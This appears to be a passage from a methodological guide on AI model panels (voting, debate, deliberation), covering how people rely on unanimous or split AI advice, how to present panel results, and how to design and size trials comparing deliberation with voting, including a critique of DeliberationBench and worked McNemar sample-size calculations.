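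Shared errors can make a panel's unanimous answers less reliable than its divided ones. In the earlier invented panel, whose members all miss the same one question in ten, unanimous answers are right 86% of the time and two-to-one majorities 89%. A user who checked that panel's unanimous answers less carefully would be taking less care where errors are more likely. A firm should measure on past cases how often its own panel's unanimous and divided answers are right, and show users those figures.

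### One adviser or several

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people use such panels. They recruited 348 people in Japan, 260 of whom took part in the comparison of panel sizes. Each person judged 50 cases, first alone and then with advice from one, three or five AIs. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the advisers didn't read one another's answers.

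People averaged 64% accuracy before seeing any advice. On the income task, they reached 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, the median was 64% with one and 68% with three. The number of advisers did not significantly affect accuracy on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The next table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

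| Task | Gave up a right answer, unanimous panel | Gave up a right answer, split panel | Corrected a wrong answer, unanimous panel | Corrected a wrong answer, split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% | 59% | 37% |

Unanimity made people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. On the reoffending and dating tasks, people facing a unanimous panel gave up right answers at least as readily as they corrected wrong ones. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so some of the difference between unanimous and split panels may come from the cases themselves. For example, a profile that misleads all three advisers may also mislead people.

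With five advisers, people still improved when one adviser dissented. When the panel split three to two, people didn't improve on any of the three tasks, and their confidence fell on two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. But a three-to-two majority is also weak evidence, so people may have had little to gain from following it.

Repeated answers can persuade people even when they all come from one source. In a small study described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said that seeing ChatGPT give the same answer several times had made them more confident. Agreement among a panel of copies of one model would provide the same weak reassurance.

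*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied how a second opinion affected people who had an AI's advice on whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, second opinions from other people reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, so accuracy didn't change significantly. Participants also took longer when the second opinion often disagreed with the AI.

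In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers labelled some of the second opinions as coming from another AI. The label made little difference. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the first AI alone.

However, most participants in the first experiment can't have read the reviews properly. The reviews totaled at least 5,600 words, and the median participant finished in 176 seconds. The results may not apply to a professional who knows the file. In a third experiment, with 336 people, second opinions worked better when people saw them only on request.

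### Arguments for one side or both

A panel can also give the person a case for each answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides in 448 sessions, and a single copy argued one side in another 448. Participants could question the models, and a session took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice.

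The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which would be a very poor record for a real adviser. In the paper's results, people ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70% of the time, they would have done as well as they did with the debate, and a more accurate adviser would have led to better results than the debate. The trial therefore supports showing both sides when the firm doesn't know which answer to trust, but it provides much less evidence about a panel that is right nine times in ten.

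*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after an exchange with a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Because the two groups started 10 points apart, it is better to compare their final scores than their changes. The final scores differ by 8.9 points, but the percentages imply only about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, which makes the standard error nearly 8 points. The improvement within the debate group is significant, but the advantage over one-sided advice could be due to chance.

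*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), an older trial, found no advantage for AI debate. Human judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after consulting a single AI. The AI debaters were poor at finding useful evidence in the text, so stronger models might do better.

A person can also argue with the AI directly. In an experiment in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), 153 people predicted whether a university had admitted certain applicants. Some discussed each applicant with an AI, some saw its recommendation with an explanation, and some worked alone.

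| | Discussion with the AI | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Wrong after wrong advice | 47% | 65% |
| Wrong after right advice | 32% | 29% |
| Median time per decision | 236 seconds | 33 seconds |

People working alone took 23 seconds, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from either group's. The AI was right only half the time, so anything that made people more sceptical of it was likely to help. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, discussion would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right about 86% of the time. That figure is rough because the difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. At $60 an hour, the extra 203 seconds cost $3.38 per decision, more than most panels cost to run.

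### Four ways to present the result

A firm can show its staff the panel's merged answer alone, the merged answer with the main dissent, each member's answer, or only the strongest objection to the answer they were about to give. The reading times below assume 150 words for an answer with its reasons, 50 words for a dissent or objection, a panel of three, and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

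| What the person sees | Reading time | Probable effect on over-reliance | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged answer only | 36 seconds | Highest, because every answer looks unanimous | Unanimous panels in Tsuchiya and Baba |
| Merged answer with dissent | 48 seconds | Lower when the panel was divided | Panels of five with one dissenter, in the same trial |
| Separate answers | 108 seconds | High when members agree, much lower when they split | Direct evidence from the same trial |
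| Strongest objection only | 12 seconds | Lower, but people may give up right answers | One-sided advice in Rahman and colleagues |

None of these trials compared the four forms or tested a panel's merged answer, so the first two rows are inferences. The reading times also exclude thinking time, which could be much longer, judging by the discussion trial.

When the single adviser in the COVID-19 trial argued against a person's first answer, 75% of the people who had been wrong changed their minds, but so did 51% of those who had been right. At those rates, a system that always objected would improve decisions only if people's first answers were wrong more than 40% of the time. It is safer for the system to object only when a panel member has independently reached a different answer.

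For most decisions, the merged answer with its dissent seems the best form to try first. Perplexity's Model Council already produces something similar. The separate answers can stay one click away. Sasahara and colleagues sensibly add that any merged answer should always keep a minority warning about a serious risk visible. The person should record their own answer before seeing the panel's, so that the firm can later tell which way the advice moved them.

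The display should also show how members voted before they read one another's answers. According to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Much of this agreement arose because members reconsidered their answers or saw the others' choices, and reading the full arguments added little. A user who saw only the final vote would have no warning of those errors.

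### When to ask an expert instead of holding another round

A split vote can go back to the panel or on to a human expert. Another round takes little effort, but it usually confirms the majority's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 73% to 83% of the two-to-one splits that became unanimous ended on the answer that started with two votes. In the *Unanimity Without Persuasion* experiments, a separate verification step corrected errors when it came before the debate but had no effect afterwards. An expert should therefore see a split case before another round of debate.

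Another round makes sense when members can check the disputed point in the file. An expert is the better choice when the dispute depends on judgement, when the file lacks a needed fact, or when one member has warned of irreversible harm. The expert must know more than the panel or be able to find out more. The people who gained nothing from a three-to-two split were not experts, and an untrained employee given a divided vote would probably gain nothing from it either.

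The break-even rule applies to referrals too. If the majority is right in a share *s* of split cases, an expert is right in a share *x*, and a referral costs *r*, then a referral pays when

(*x* − *s*)*L* > *r*

where *L* is again the loss from a mistake. Suppose the majority is right in 80% of split cases, the expert would be right in 95%, and an opinion costs $150. The firm should then refer split cases when a mistake costs more than $1,000, and accept the majority's answer below that. Without such a limit, a panel of three independent advisers at 80% would send nearly half of its cases to the expert.

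*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a referral of this kind in medicine. Panels of doctors and a group of AI models had diagnosed the same hospital patients. The researchers took 20 cases in which the models' consensus differed most from the doctors' diagnosis and showed both diagnoses to the most senior clinicians. The models might all have made the same mistake, or the first doctors might have been wrong, and another discussion among the models could not have shown which. The researchers did this to evaluate the models, so it doesn't show whether AI advice improves doctors' decisions.

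An expert who sees both diagnoses can weigh the arguments, but those arguments can also sway the expert, as they can any other user. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead favours having the person and the AI answer independently and combining their answers with a rule. A firm can get part of the benefit by having the expert write down a provisional view before reading the panel's reasons.

If the firm consults several experts, it should probably collect their votes without holding a meeting. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, combining the votes of people who had each read a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. In another condition, people read the debate and then discussed the question in small groups, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The participants were not experts, and specialists with different knowledge may have more to tell one another.

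If only split cases are referred to an expert, the expert can't catch the panel's unanimous mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for panels of AI models that give medical second opinions, warns against treating consensus as a measure of quality, because studies of hospital teams show that they can agree and still be wrong. The random audit recommended for gates therefore makes sense here too. It makes sense to mix the unanimous cases in with the split ones without labels, because an expert who knows that the panel agreed may check them less carefully.

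## Designing a trial that isolates the effect of deliberation

A deliberating panel uses more models than a single call, produces more answers, and gives each member a second attempt and more text to read. If a trial compares only the two, nobody can tell which of these differences changed the result. A better trial runs the same cases through several methods, called arms, that add these features one at a time.

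### What each arm isolates

| Arm | What happens | Compare it with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | One model answers once | – | The starting error rate |
| Best model, whole budget | The model with the best record answers alone and may use as much computation as the panel | One call | What more computation adds without other models |
| Vote | Panel members answer separately and the commonest answer wins | One call | What more answers and more models add |
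| Judge | A judge model reads the members' first answers and picks one | Vote | What weighing reasons adds to counting answers |
| Revising alone | Each member revises its own answer without seeing the others, then they vote | Vote | What a second attempt adds |
| Filler | Each member revises after reading answers to unrelated cases, as long as its peers' answers would be | Revising alone | What a longer prompt does |
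| Full deliberation | Members revise after reading one another's answers, then vote | Filler | What the content of the other answers adds |
| Gated deliberation | A gate sends some cases to deliberation and keeps the vote for the rest | A random gate that sends the same share | Whether the gate picks the right cases |

A version of the fifth arm in which one model revises its own answer uses less compute, but it also differs from the deliberation arm in the number of answers.

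The two arms must differ only in whether the models deliberate. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave their models the same kind of revision prompt with and without the other members' answers, so the wording is unlikely to explain the difference in results. If deliberation ends with a judge, the comparison arms should end with the same judge. The arms should also have access to the same tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems and reports that the two sides had unequal tools in one result, a lead of 96.5% to 57.0%.

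The filler arm is the hardest to build. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced each peer's message with one about a different question, cut or repeated to the same number of characters. On 250 academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.7% after a real exchange and 55.0% after filler, so the content of the messages added little, if anything. But matching the length of the messages doesn't guarantee that both arms use the same number of tokens. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, the filler arm used 48% more tokens than the real exchange. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics test, the filler arm used 11% to 26% fewer tokens, depending on the model, so a trial should record token use in both arms.

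### The smallest useful set

Four arms are enough for most firms: the present method, a vote with a matched budget, revising alone, and full deliberation. If deliberation beats both the vote and revising alone, the exchange between models is probably worth having. If it beats only the vote, the gain may come from the second attempt, which the firm can get for less by having models revise alone. Most firms can leave out the filler arm, which helps explain a result but isn't a method any firm would use.

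The vote baseline is essential. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single call and the same study reported a vote or similar baseline. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared or reversed against that stronger baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so 53 in 123 isn't a general rate, but the result can depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

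When the answers are free text, no program can count votes, so a judge that picks from several drafts should replace the voting arm. If the panel mixes models and one has a clearly better record, the trial should also include an arm that takes a vote among several answers from that model alone.

Arms can share their first answers, which saves calls and removes some of the chance variation from the comparison. Suppose a panel has three members and holds one exchange. The first answers take three calls, the exchange takes three more, and revising alone takes another three. Adding six more answers to the first three gives a vote of nine. The four arms therefore need 15 calls per case, assuming that the present method is one call to a panel member. Filler, a judge and one long answer from the best model add only five more calls. The one-call and gated arms need no extra calls, because an analyst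 can work out their results from the saved answers.

The cost of scoring is a better reason to leave arms out. If a reviewer takes ten minutes over each answer and earns $60 an hour, scoring 300 cases costs $12,000 with four arms and $24,000 with eight.

### Which budget to match

A trial can match methods on calls, tokens read, tokens written, money or elapsed time, and this choice determines how many answers are in the vote that deliberation has to beat. The seven-call debate that Hu and colleagues priced illustrates this well because its answers were only a few words long.

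| Measure | One answer | One debate | Answers that match one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Tokens read | about 2,000 | about 14,000 | 7 |
| Tokens written | 9 | 518 | 58 |
| Money | $0.00044 | $0.00319 | 7 |
| Elapsed time | one call | four calls in a row | no fixed number, since answers can run side by side |

Hu and colleagues call their 960-token limit a ceiling rather than a budget. The limit was the same for both methods, but the vote of three typically generated 26 tokens and the debate 518.

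A single model may also leave most of its token budget unused. On hard multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna allowed a single copy of Qwen2.5-7B ten times the usual output, but it stopped on its own after using an average of 619 tokens in total. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports a similar problem with Gemini 2.5, whose visible reasoning levelled off well below the budget requested in a single call. To address this, the paper added an arm that prompted the model to list ambiguities and weigh different interpretations before answering. Another solution is to take a vote among several long answers.

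Deliberation and voting don't need exactly equal budgets, but as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, the direction of the difference determines what a trial can show. A trial can show that deliberation beats a vote for reasons other than a larger budget only if the vote used at least as much. To rule out a gain from deliberation, it is enough that the vote did as well while using no more. When Hu and colleagues tested Llama, debate beat the vote but used 2.4 times the vote's budget, so that result can't show that the exchange helped.

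Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as a deliberation. With *n* members and *r* rounds, it is

*nr* + *n*(*n* − 1)(*r* − 1)*f*

where *f* is the answer's share of all the tokens in a single call. The first term counts the panel's own calls, and the second converts what members read of one another's answers into extra answers. The formula assumes that members see only the latest round. The table applies it to three members with one exchange and answers of 300 tokens. The last column adapts it to money, assuming that written tokens cost five times as much as read ones.

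| Length of question and documents | Vote with the same tokens | Vote for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 10.5 answers | 7.1 answers |
| 2,000 tokens | 6.8 answers | 6.5 answers |
| 20,000 tokens | 6.1 answers | 6.1 answers |

A designer should round these up. Matching the number of calls is nearly enough when the file is long, because the file makes up most of the tokens in every call. But on a short question, a vote of six would use far fewer tokens than the deliberation. Huang and Caragea sensibly called their ten-call comparison "call-comparable" and left users to decide whether the extra reading was worthwhile.

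The size of the token budget can also affect the result. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) made reading and writing share one limited window. If the window holds 3,000 tokens, and the question and each peer's message take 300 each, a member of a panel of three has 2,100 tokens left for its own reasoning, but a member of a panel of eight has only 600. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, the vote matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. Its advantage was largest in tight windows and almost vanished in a loose one. A trial with a very tight limit could therefore lead to rejecting a panel that would do no harm in ordinary use. It is best to test the limit the system will have in service and, if money allows, one twice as large.

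For a firm that buys its models by the token, cost is usually the right measure to match. If a decision has a deadline, elapsed time may matter more, and then a large vote or one long answer can be a strong alternative to deliberation. The plan should name one measure to match and require a record of the others.

### Making the class the main question

An average can hide opposite effects in different classes of decision, so the trial should compare the classes directly. A factorial trial tests every combination of several features. Schneider and Schramm used a small one for forecasts, varying both the mix of models and how the information was divided. A firm also needs to test each method on each class of decision.

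Suppose a trial compares two classes of cases, three methods (matched vote, revising alone and deliberation), two kinds of panel (copies of one model and different models) and two ways of giving out the documents (everything to everyone, or a part to each). That makes 24 combinations, but the trial needs only two groups of cases, one for each class. A model starts each call with no memory of the last one unless the software supplies it, so the same contract can go through all twelve combinations of method, panel and information, which would be impossible with human panels.

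An invented result shows what to report:

| Class | Cases | Matched vote | Deliberation | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to prices and dates | 150 | 84% | 90% | +6 points |
| Changes to liability clauses | 150 | 80% | 76% | −4 points |
| Both | 300 | 82% | 83% | +1 point |

The 10-point difference between the two net effects is more useful than the average, which would suggest deliberating on everything. Statisticians call this difference the interaction between class and method. The plan should specify the net effect in each class and the difference between classes as the main results before anyone sees the answers. Finding a significant effect in only one class isn't enough to show that the classes differ, because two similar effects can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Measuring an interaction takes more cases than measuring an average, so two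 or three classes are plenty. Questions about specific combinations of panel, information and class can stay exploratory.

Each kind of panel should answer every case. If the trial includes copies of one model, the most useful model to copy is the one with the best record.

If a trial divides the documents among the models, it needs another arm in which one model reads them all. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B a task with four candidates. Every copy saw the same four criteria favouring the wrong candidate, plus two of six further criteria favouring the right one.

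| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among copies with partial evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Debate among copies with partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| The same debate with filler messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

The panel did worse than random guessing, although a trial with only the first two rows would show debate more than doubling accuracy. A firm that has the whole file could give it to one model instead. When filler replaced the real messages (third row), the copies scored at about chance, which suggests that the real messages did some harm. The test used only a small model, and a stronger one might combine the evidence better.

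### What to measure

The primary measure should be the one the firm would use to make its decision. For most firms this is the total cost per case, which is the losses from all wrong decisions plus the cost of running the method, divided by the number of cases. Analysts should use each case's own loss rather than the average for its class.

The help and hurt rates explain a change in that total. They are worth reporting against both the present method and the matched vote.

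Debate can worsen calibration even when accuracy stays the same. In the test on academic questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that voting on the first answers would have lowered accuracy by less than a point compared with debate, a difference that could be due to chance. But the debates ended in unanimous wrong answers on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test, copies of Qwen2.5-7B reported an average confidence of 95.1% after debating multiple-choice questions, but only 59.9% of their answers were right. Their confidence was 1.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points after revising alone. A firm that uses agreement or confidence to decide which cases a person should check would lose part of that safeguard.

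The trial report should list the largest losses separately. In a trial of 300 contracts, a single $2 million mistake adds $6,667 to the average loss, which could outweigh every other difference between the arms. Such a case should stay in the data, but one case is too few to estimate reliably how often such mistakes happen. The report should give the average with and without it, and someone should read the transcript to see how the mistake arose.

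The median completion time doesn't show how long the slow cases take. Each round lasts until its slowest member replies. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being slow, a panel of three has a 27% chance of delay in one round and a 47% chance over two. The trial should therefore report the time within which 95% of cases finished, along with any minutes staff spent reading.

### Scoring answers without knowing the method

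People who expect deliberation to work may mark its answers generously, so scorers shouldn't know which arm produced an answer. Even without a label, a panel's answer may give itself away by mentioning "the other responses" or being noticeably longer, so every arm should use the same format, such as one final answer followed by reasons of no more than 150 words. Scorers should see the answers in random order. At the end, they can guess which method produced each answer, and if they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

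A program can score the answers when there is a number to compare or a set of tests to run. Models tend to favour certain letters in multiple-choice questions, so Bertalanič and Fortuna shuffled the options.

A model that does the scoring should have no other part in the trial and should receive a reference answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* used the same instructions and judge for all its methods, which is good practice. But its judge checked whether the right answer appeared in the response, which can favour a panel because a joint answer that reports both the majority's view and the dissent contains two candidates, either of which may be right. Requiring a single final answer solves this.

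A model may also have seen a public question and its answer in training. Deliberation then has fewer mistakes to correct, and the results are weak evidence about new cases. Forecasting questions should resolve after training ended for every model in the trial, including the judge. If the models can search, the software must block pages published after the forecast date. Developers don't always give precise training dates, so researchers can ask each model the questions without any documents. Suspiciously good answers about recent events are a reason to choose later questions.

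The safest forecasting questions are about events that haven't happened yet. The firm records each forecast with its date and waits for the outcome. This favours questions that resolve within weeks, which may not resemble the firm's longer-term bets. For decisions other than forecasts, the firm's unpublished files are the best source of questions that no model was trained on.

### What DeliberationBench can teach

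*DeliberationBench*, from January 2026, reported that deliberation lost by a wide margin, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. It had 270 questions with researched reference answers: 105 on specialist subjects, 83 on reasoning and 82 on facts. Five small models wrote draft answers, and four methods each selected one of the drafts.

| Method | How it chose | Tokens per question | Share of wins |
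|---|---|---|---|
| Best-answer selection | GPT-4o compared the five drafts | 6,400 | 82.5% |
| Debate | GPT-4o chose after five models had each defended one draft | 15,884 | 13.8% |
| Blind ranking | GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts | 6,323 | 3.2% |
| Rubric scoring | A model scored each draft on several criteria | 8,346 | 0.6% |

The first problem is that GPT-4o picked its favourite draft for best-answer selection and then judged that draft against the other methods' choices. If all the methods drew on the same drafts, a perfectly consistent judge would never prefer another one. The 82.5% therefore partly measures how often GPT-4o agreed with itself. Best-answer selection kept a sixfold lead even when the drafts largely agreed, which hints at this effect, since a difference in correctness could hardly explain such a lead.

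Blind ranking had a further handicap, because its judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a weaker model than the one behind best-answer selection. Its poor result could come from the method or from the judge. (It also used slightly fewer tokens than best-answer selection, although the paper describes all three deliberation methods as more expensive.)

The shares of wins are also unclear. The paper describes comparing each method separately with best-answer selection, but the wins add up to 271 for 270 questions, about what a four-way contest with one winner per question would produce. It doesn't explain what happened when two methods picked the same draft. None of the methods had panel members revise their answers after reading each other's, so the trial compared ways of choosing a draft.

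Comparing best-answer selection with debate is still informative, because both ended with a choice by GPT-4o and debate differed mainly by adding the defenders' arguments. Those arguments made debate 2.5 times as expensive and didn't lead to answers that GPT-4o preferred.

A second judge gives this some support. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with GPT-4o's verdict 68.4% of the time overall and 78.1% of the time when best-answer selection had won. Haiku hadn't chosen those answers, so the check avoids self-agreement. If both rates cover all the questions, Haiku also judged best-answer selection the winner on at least 64% of them. The two judges agreed only about 23% of the time when GPT-4o had preferred another method.

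However, Haiku was on the panel and may have favoured its own drafts. Two judges can also share a preference for polished writing. The evidence supports the claim that models preferred the answers from simple selection, but it doesn't show whether those answers were right more often. Comparing them with the reference answers could have settled that.

A redesign would need only a few changes:

1. Save one set of five drafts for each question and give the same set to every method.
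2. Use the same judge wherever a method needs one.
3. Add an arm in which members read one another's drafts and revise, and another in which they revise alone.
4. Let best-answer selection spend as much as the debate, for example by repeating the comparison with the drafts in different orders and taking a vote.
5. Have reviewers mark the drafts against the reference answers, and count two equally good answers as a tie.

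The last change adds less work than it seems to, because all the selection methods choose from the same drafts. Reviewers would mark 1,350 drafts once, however many such methods the trial compared, and only the revised answers would need separate marking. Reviewers also couldn't favour a method when marking the drafts, because they couldn't tell which method would choose each one.

The analysis could then focus on the questions where GPT-4o chose different drafts with and without the defenders. If the defence changed GPT-4o's choice from a wrong draft to a right one more often than the reverse, the arguments helped.

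### A protocol to fix in advance

A written plan prevents the team from choosing a favourable analysis later. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through twenty multi-agent designs, none of which had a real advantage. A test that ignored the search wrongly indicated a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a test that allowed for it. A firm should do its tuning on pilot cases and keep those cases out of the trial.

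The pilot should also settle technical limits, such as the maximum answer length. When Bertalanič and Fortuna allowed 350 tokens per answer on multiple-choice questions, 82.2% of Ministral's final answers were unreadable under debate, compared with 30.3% when it revised alone, and debate trailed by 26.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points. Excluding unreadable answers wouldn't have been fair, because the debate arm had far more of them.

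The stopping rule matters because chance differences appear and disappear as results arrive. A team that tests at the 5% level each time another 20% of the cases are complete, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

The example below is for the invented firm that reviews contracts. The firm should give a dated copy to someone outside the team and record any later change and the reason for it.

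| Item | What the firm fixes before the trial |
|---|---|
| Question | Does one exchange among three models lower the total cost per amended contract? |
| Classes | Changes to prices and dates; changes to liability clauses. A clerk assigns each contract by written rules before any model answers. |
| Arms | Present method (one call); vote of nine; revising alone; full deliberation |
| Settings | Exact model versions, prompts, documents, token limits and final voting rule, all taken from the pilot |
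| Budget | The vote costs at least as much as deliberation. The software records calls, tokens read and written, and elapsed time in every arm. |
| Primary measure | Losses from wrong decisions plus the cost of the method, per contract, in each class; then the difference between classes |
| Other measures | Help and hurt rates against the present method and the vote; calibration; the ten largest losses; median and 95th-percentile time |
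| Scoring | Two lawyers mark each answer without knowing the arm or each other's mark. A third settles disagreements. |
| Threshold | Adopt deliberation in a class only if it costs less in total than each of the other three arms, and the 95% confidence interval for each difference excludes zero. Otherwise keep the present method, unless another arm passes the same test against it. |
| Exclusions | Remove a contract from all arms if the lawyers can't agree on a right answer, and decide this before seeing any model's answer. After a technical fault, rerun every arm. Count an unreadable answer as a failure, at the cost of having a person decide. |
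| Stopping rule | Fix the number of contracts in each class from the pilot and analyse the results once, after the lawyers have marked them all. Stop early only if a fault makes the answers unusable, and then start again with new contracts. |

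## Measuring the effect in each class

The number of cases a trial needs depends on how often the two methods give different results and how strongly those differences favor one method. In the contract example, the firm could measure the effect of deliberation on amended contracts in about two years. For irreversible commitments, this would take more than 160 years, so the firm has to rely on other evidence.

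### Counting only the disagreements

When both methods answer the same cases, only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which is better. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only these cases. If the methods were equally good, each such case would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as these cases did.

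Suppose the firm runs both methods on a year's 400 amended contracts, and deliberation corrects 24 decisions and spoils 12, as the example assumes. A fair coin tossed 36 times splits 24 to 12 or more unevenly 6.5% of the time, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level even though deliberation performed as well as the firm had hoped.

A common approximation to the test gives 4.6% for the same counts, which passes. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar conflict when comparing two models on a public leaderboard, where the approximation gave 4.9% and the exact test 5.4%. In Kotawala's simulations, both versions kept false positives close to 5%, and the exact test detected real differences slightly less often. Either version is acceptable, but the trial plan should specify one.

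In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends paired comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and pairing removes that shared variation without requiring more data. Across 40 pairs of models, Kotawala found that a formula for separate samples typically required about twice as many questions as the paired formula.

### How many cases each class needs

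With *a* as the help rate and *b* as the hurt rate, the number of cases that gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at a two-sided 5% level is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

The square of the first bracket is 7.85. Kotawala's version subtracts (*a* − *b*)² from *a* + *b*, which lowers the results that follow by at most 1%.

| Class | Methods differ (*a* + *b*) | Net effect (*a* − *b*) | Cases needed | Disagreements among them | Time at present volume |
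|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewals | 4.5% | −0.5 points | 14,100 | 640 | 1.4 years |
| Amended contracts | 9% | +3 points | 780 | 70 | 2 years |
| Irreversible commitments | 10% | −2 points | 1,960 | 200 | 163 years |

Two methods are easier to compare when they rarely disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) treats a gain of 3.0 points as more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of video questions, because the methods behind the 3.0-point gain disagreed less often.

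The fifth column matters for the budget. When a decision has only two possible answers, such as approving a contract or sending it back, and the two methods differ, exactly one of them is right. Lawyers then need to mark only the disputed contracts, about 70 out of 780. With free-text answers, both methods can be wrong in different ways, so this saving shrinks.

The disagreement rate is often the least certain figure in the plan. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, suggest checking it partway through, without learning which method is ahead, and adjusting the number of cases. They prove that this doesn't raise the false-positive rate. In the contract example, if the methods differed on 15% of the first 200 amended contracts instead of 9%, the firm would need about 1,310 contracts to detect the same 3-point effect. The firm shouldn't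 check too early, because in simulations of an eye-surgery trial, checking after 15 patients led to an average total of 96 patients, compared with 79 when checking after 60.

Three complications can raise the numbers in the table. The first is that losses vary in size. If the firm measures dollars instead of right answers, it needs twice as many cases when the standard deviation of the losses equals their average, assuming the size of a loss is unrelated to which method is right. The firm can then use the bootstrap, which redraws the cases at random many times, to estimate how much the average saving varies.

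Related cases also provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage of text tripled the standard error on one reading test. If each customer has ten amended contracts, and the effects of deliberation on them correlate at 0.1, the firm needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many contracts, or about 1,490.

Finally, a calculator can give the wrong number of cases. Kotawala shows that a common shortcut gave 515 cases when the right number was 1,028. The shortcut takes the size of one group from a calculator for separate groups and adjusts it for the correlation between methods.

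### Decisions that are rare and grave

Ten years of files would give the firm 120 irreversible commitments. If the methods differ on 10% of them, the firm would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were 8 points or more. A significant result would also be misleading, because the measured effect would have to be at least 5.7 points to be significant, almost three times the true effect in the example.

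Old cases are still the best place to start, as long as the models see only what the firm knew at the time. For example, the firm has to remove letters written after the contract failed. Its records also may not show how rejected contracts would have turned out.

Running both methods several times on each file makes a small collection more informative because it averages out the randomness in the models' answers. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest reliably detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repetition can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of contracts.

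A firm can measure the effect in each class by having a lawyer insert flaws into sound contracts, so that it knows the right answers. This assumes that planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones. The firm also needs to weight the results by how common each class is in practice. Suppose deliberation has a net effect of +10 points on flawed contracts and −4 on sound ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an average of +3 points. If only one real contract in ten is flawed, the average effect in practice is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6 points.

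When nobody can know the right answer, experts can judge which decision was sounder without knowing which method produced it. This avoids blaming a good decision for bad luck. But if the experts pick the better decision only 85% of the time, the measured net effect shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the trial needs about twice as many cases to detect it.

Partial pooling combines the evidence from a small class with results from the others. Suppose the firm runs both methods on 60 old commitments, and deliberation corrects one decision and spoils four. The class's own estimate is −5 points, with a standard error of 3.7. Suppose also that the average effect across the firm's other classes is +1 point, and that the true effects of individual classes vary around this average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The weight on the class's own result is then

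3² / (3² + 3.7²) = 0.40

and the combined estimate is 0.40 × (−5) + 0.60 × 1 = −1.4 points. The chance that the true effect is positive is about 27%, although a normal approximation is rough with only five disagreements.

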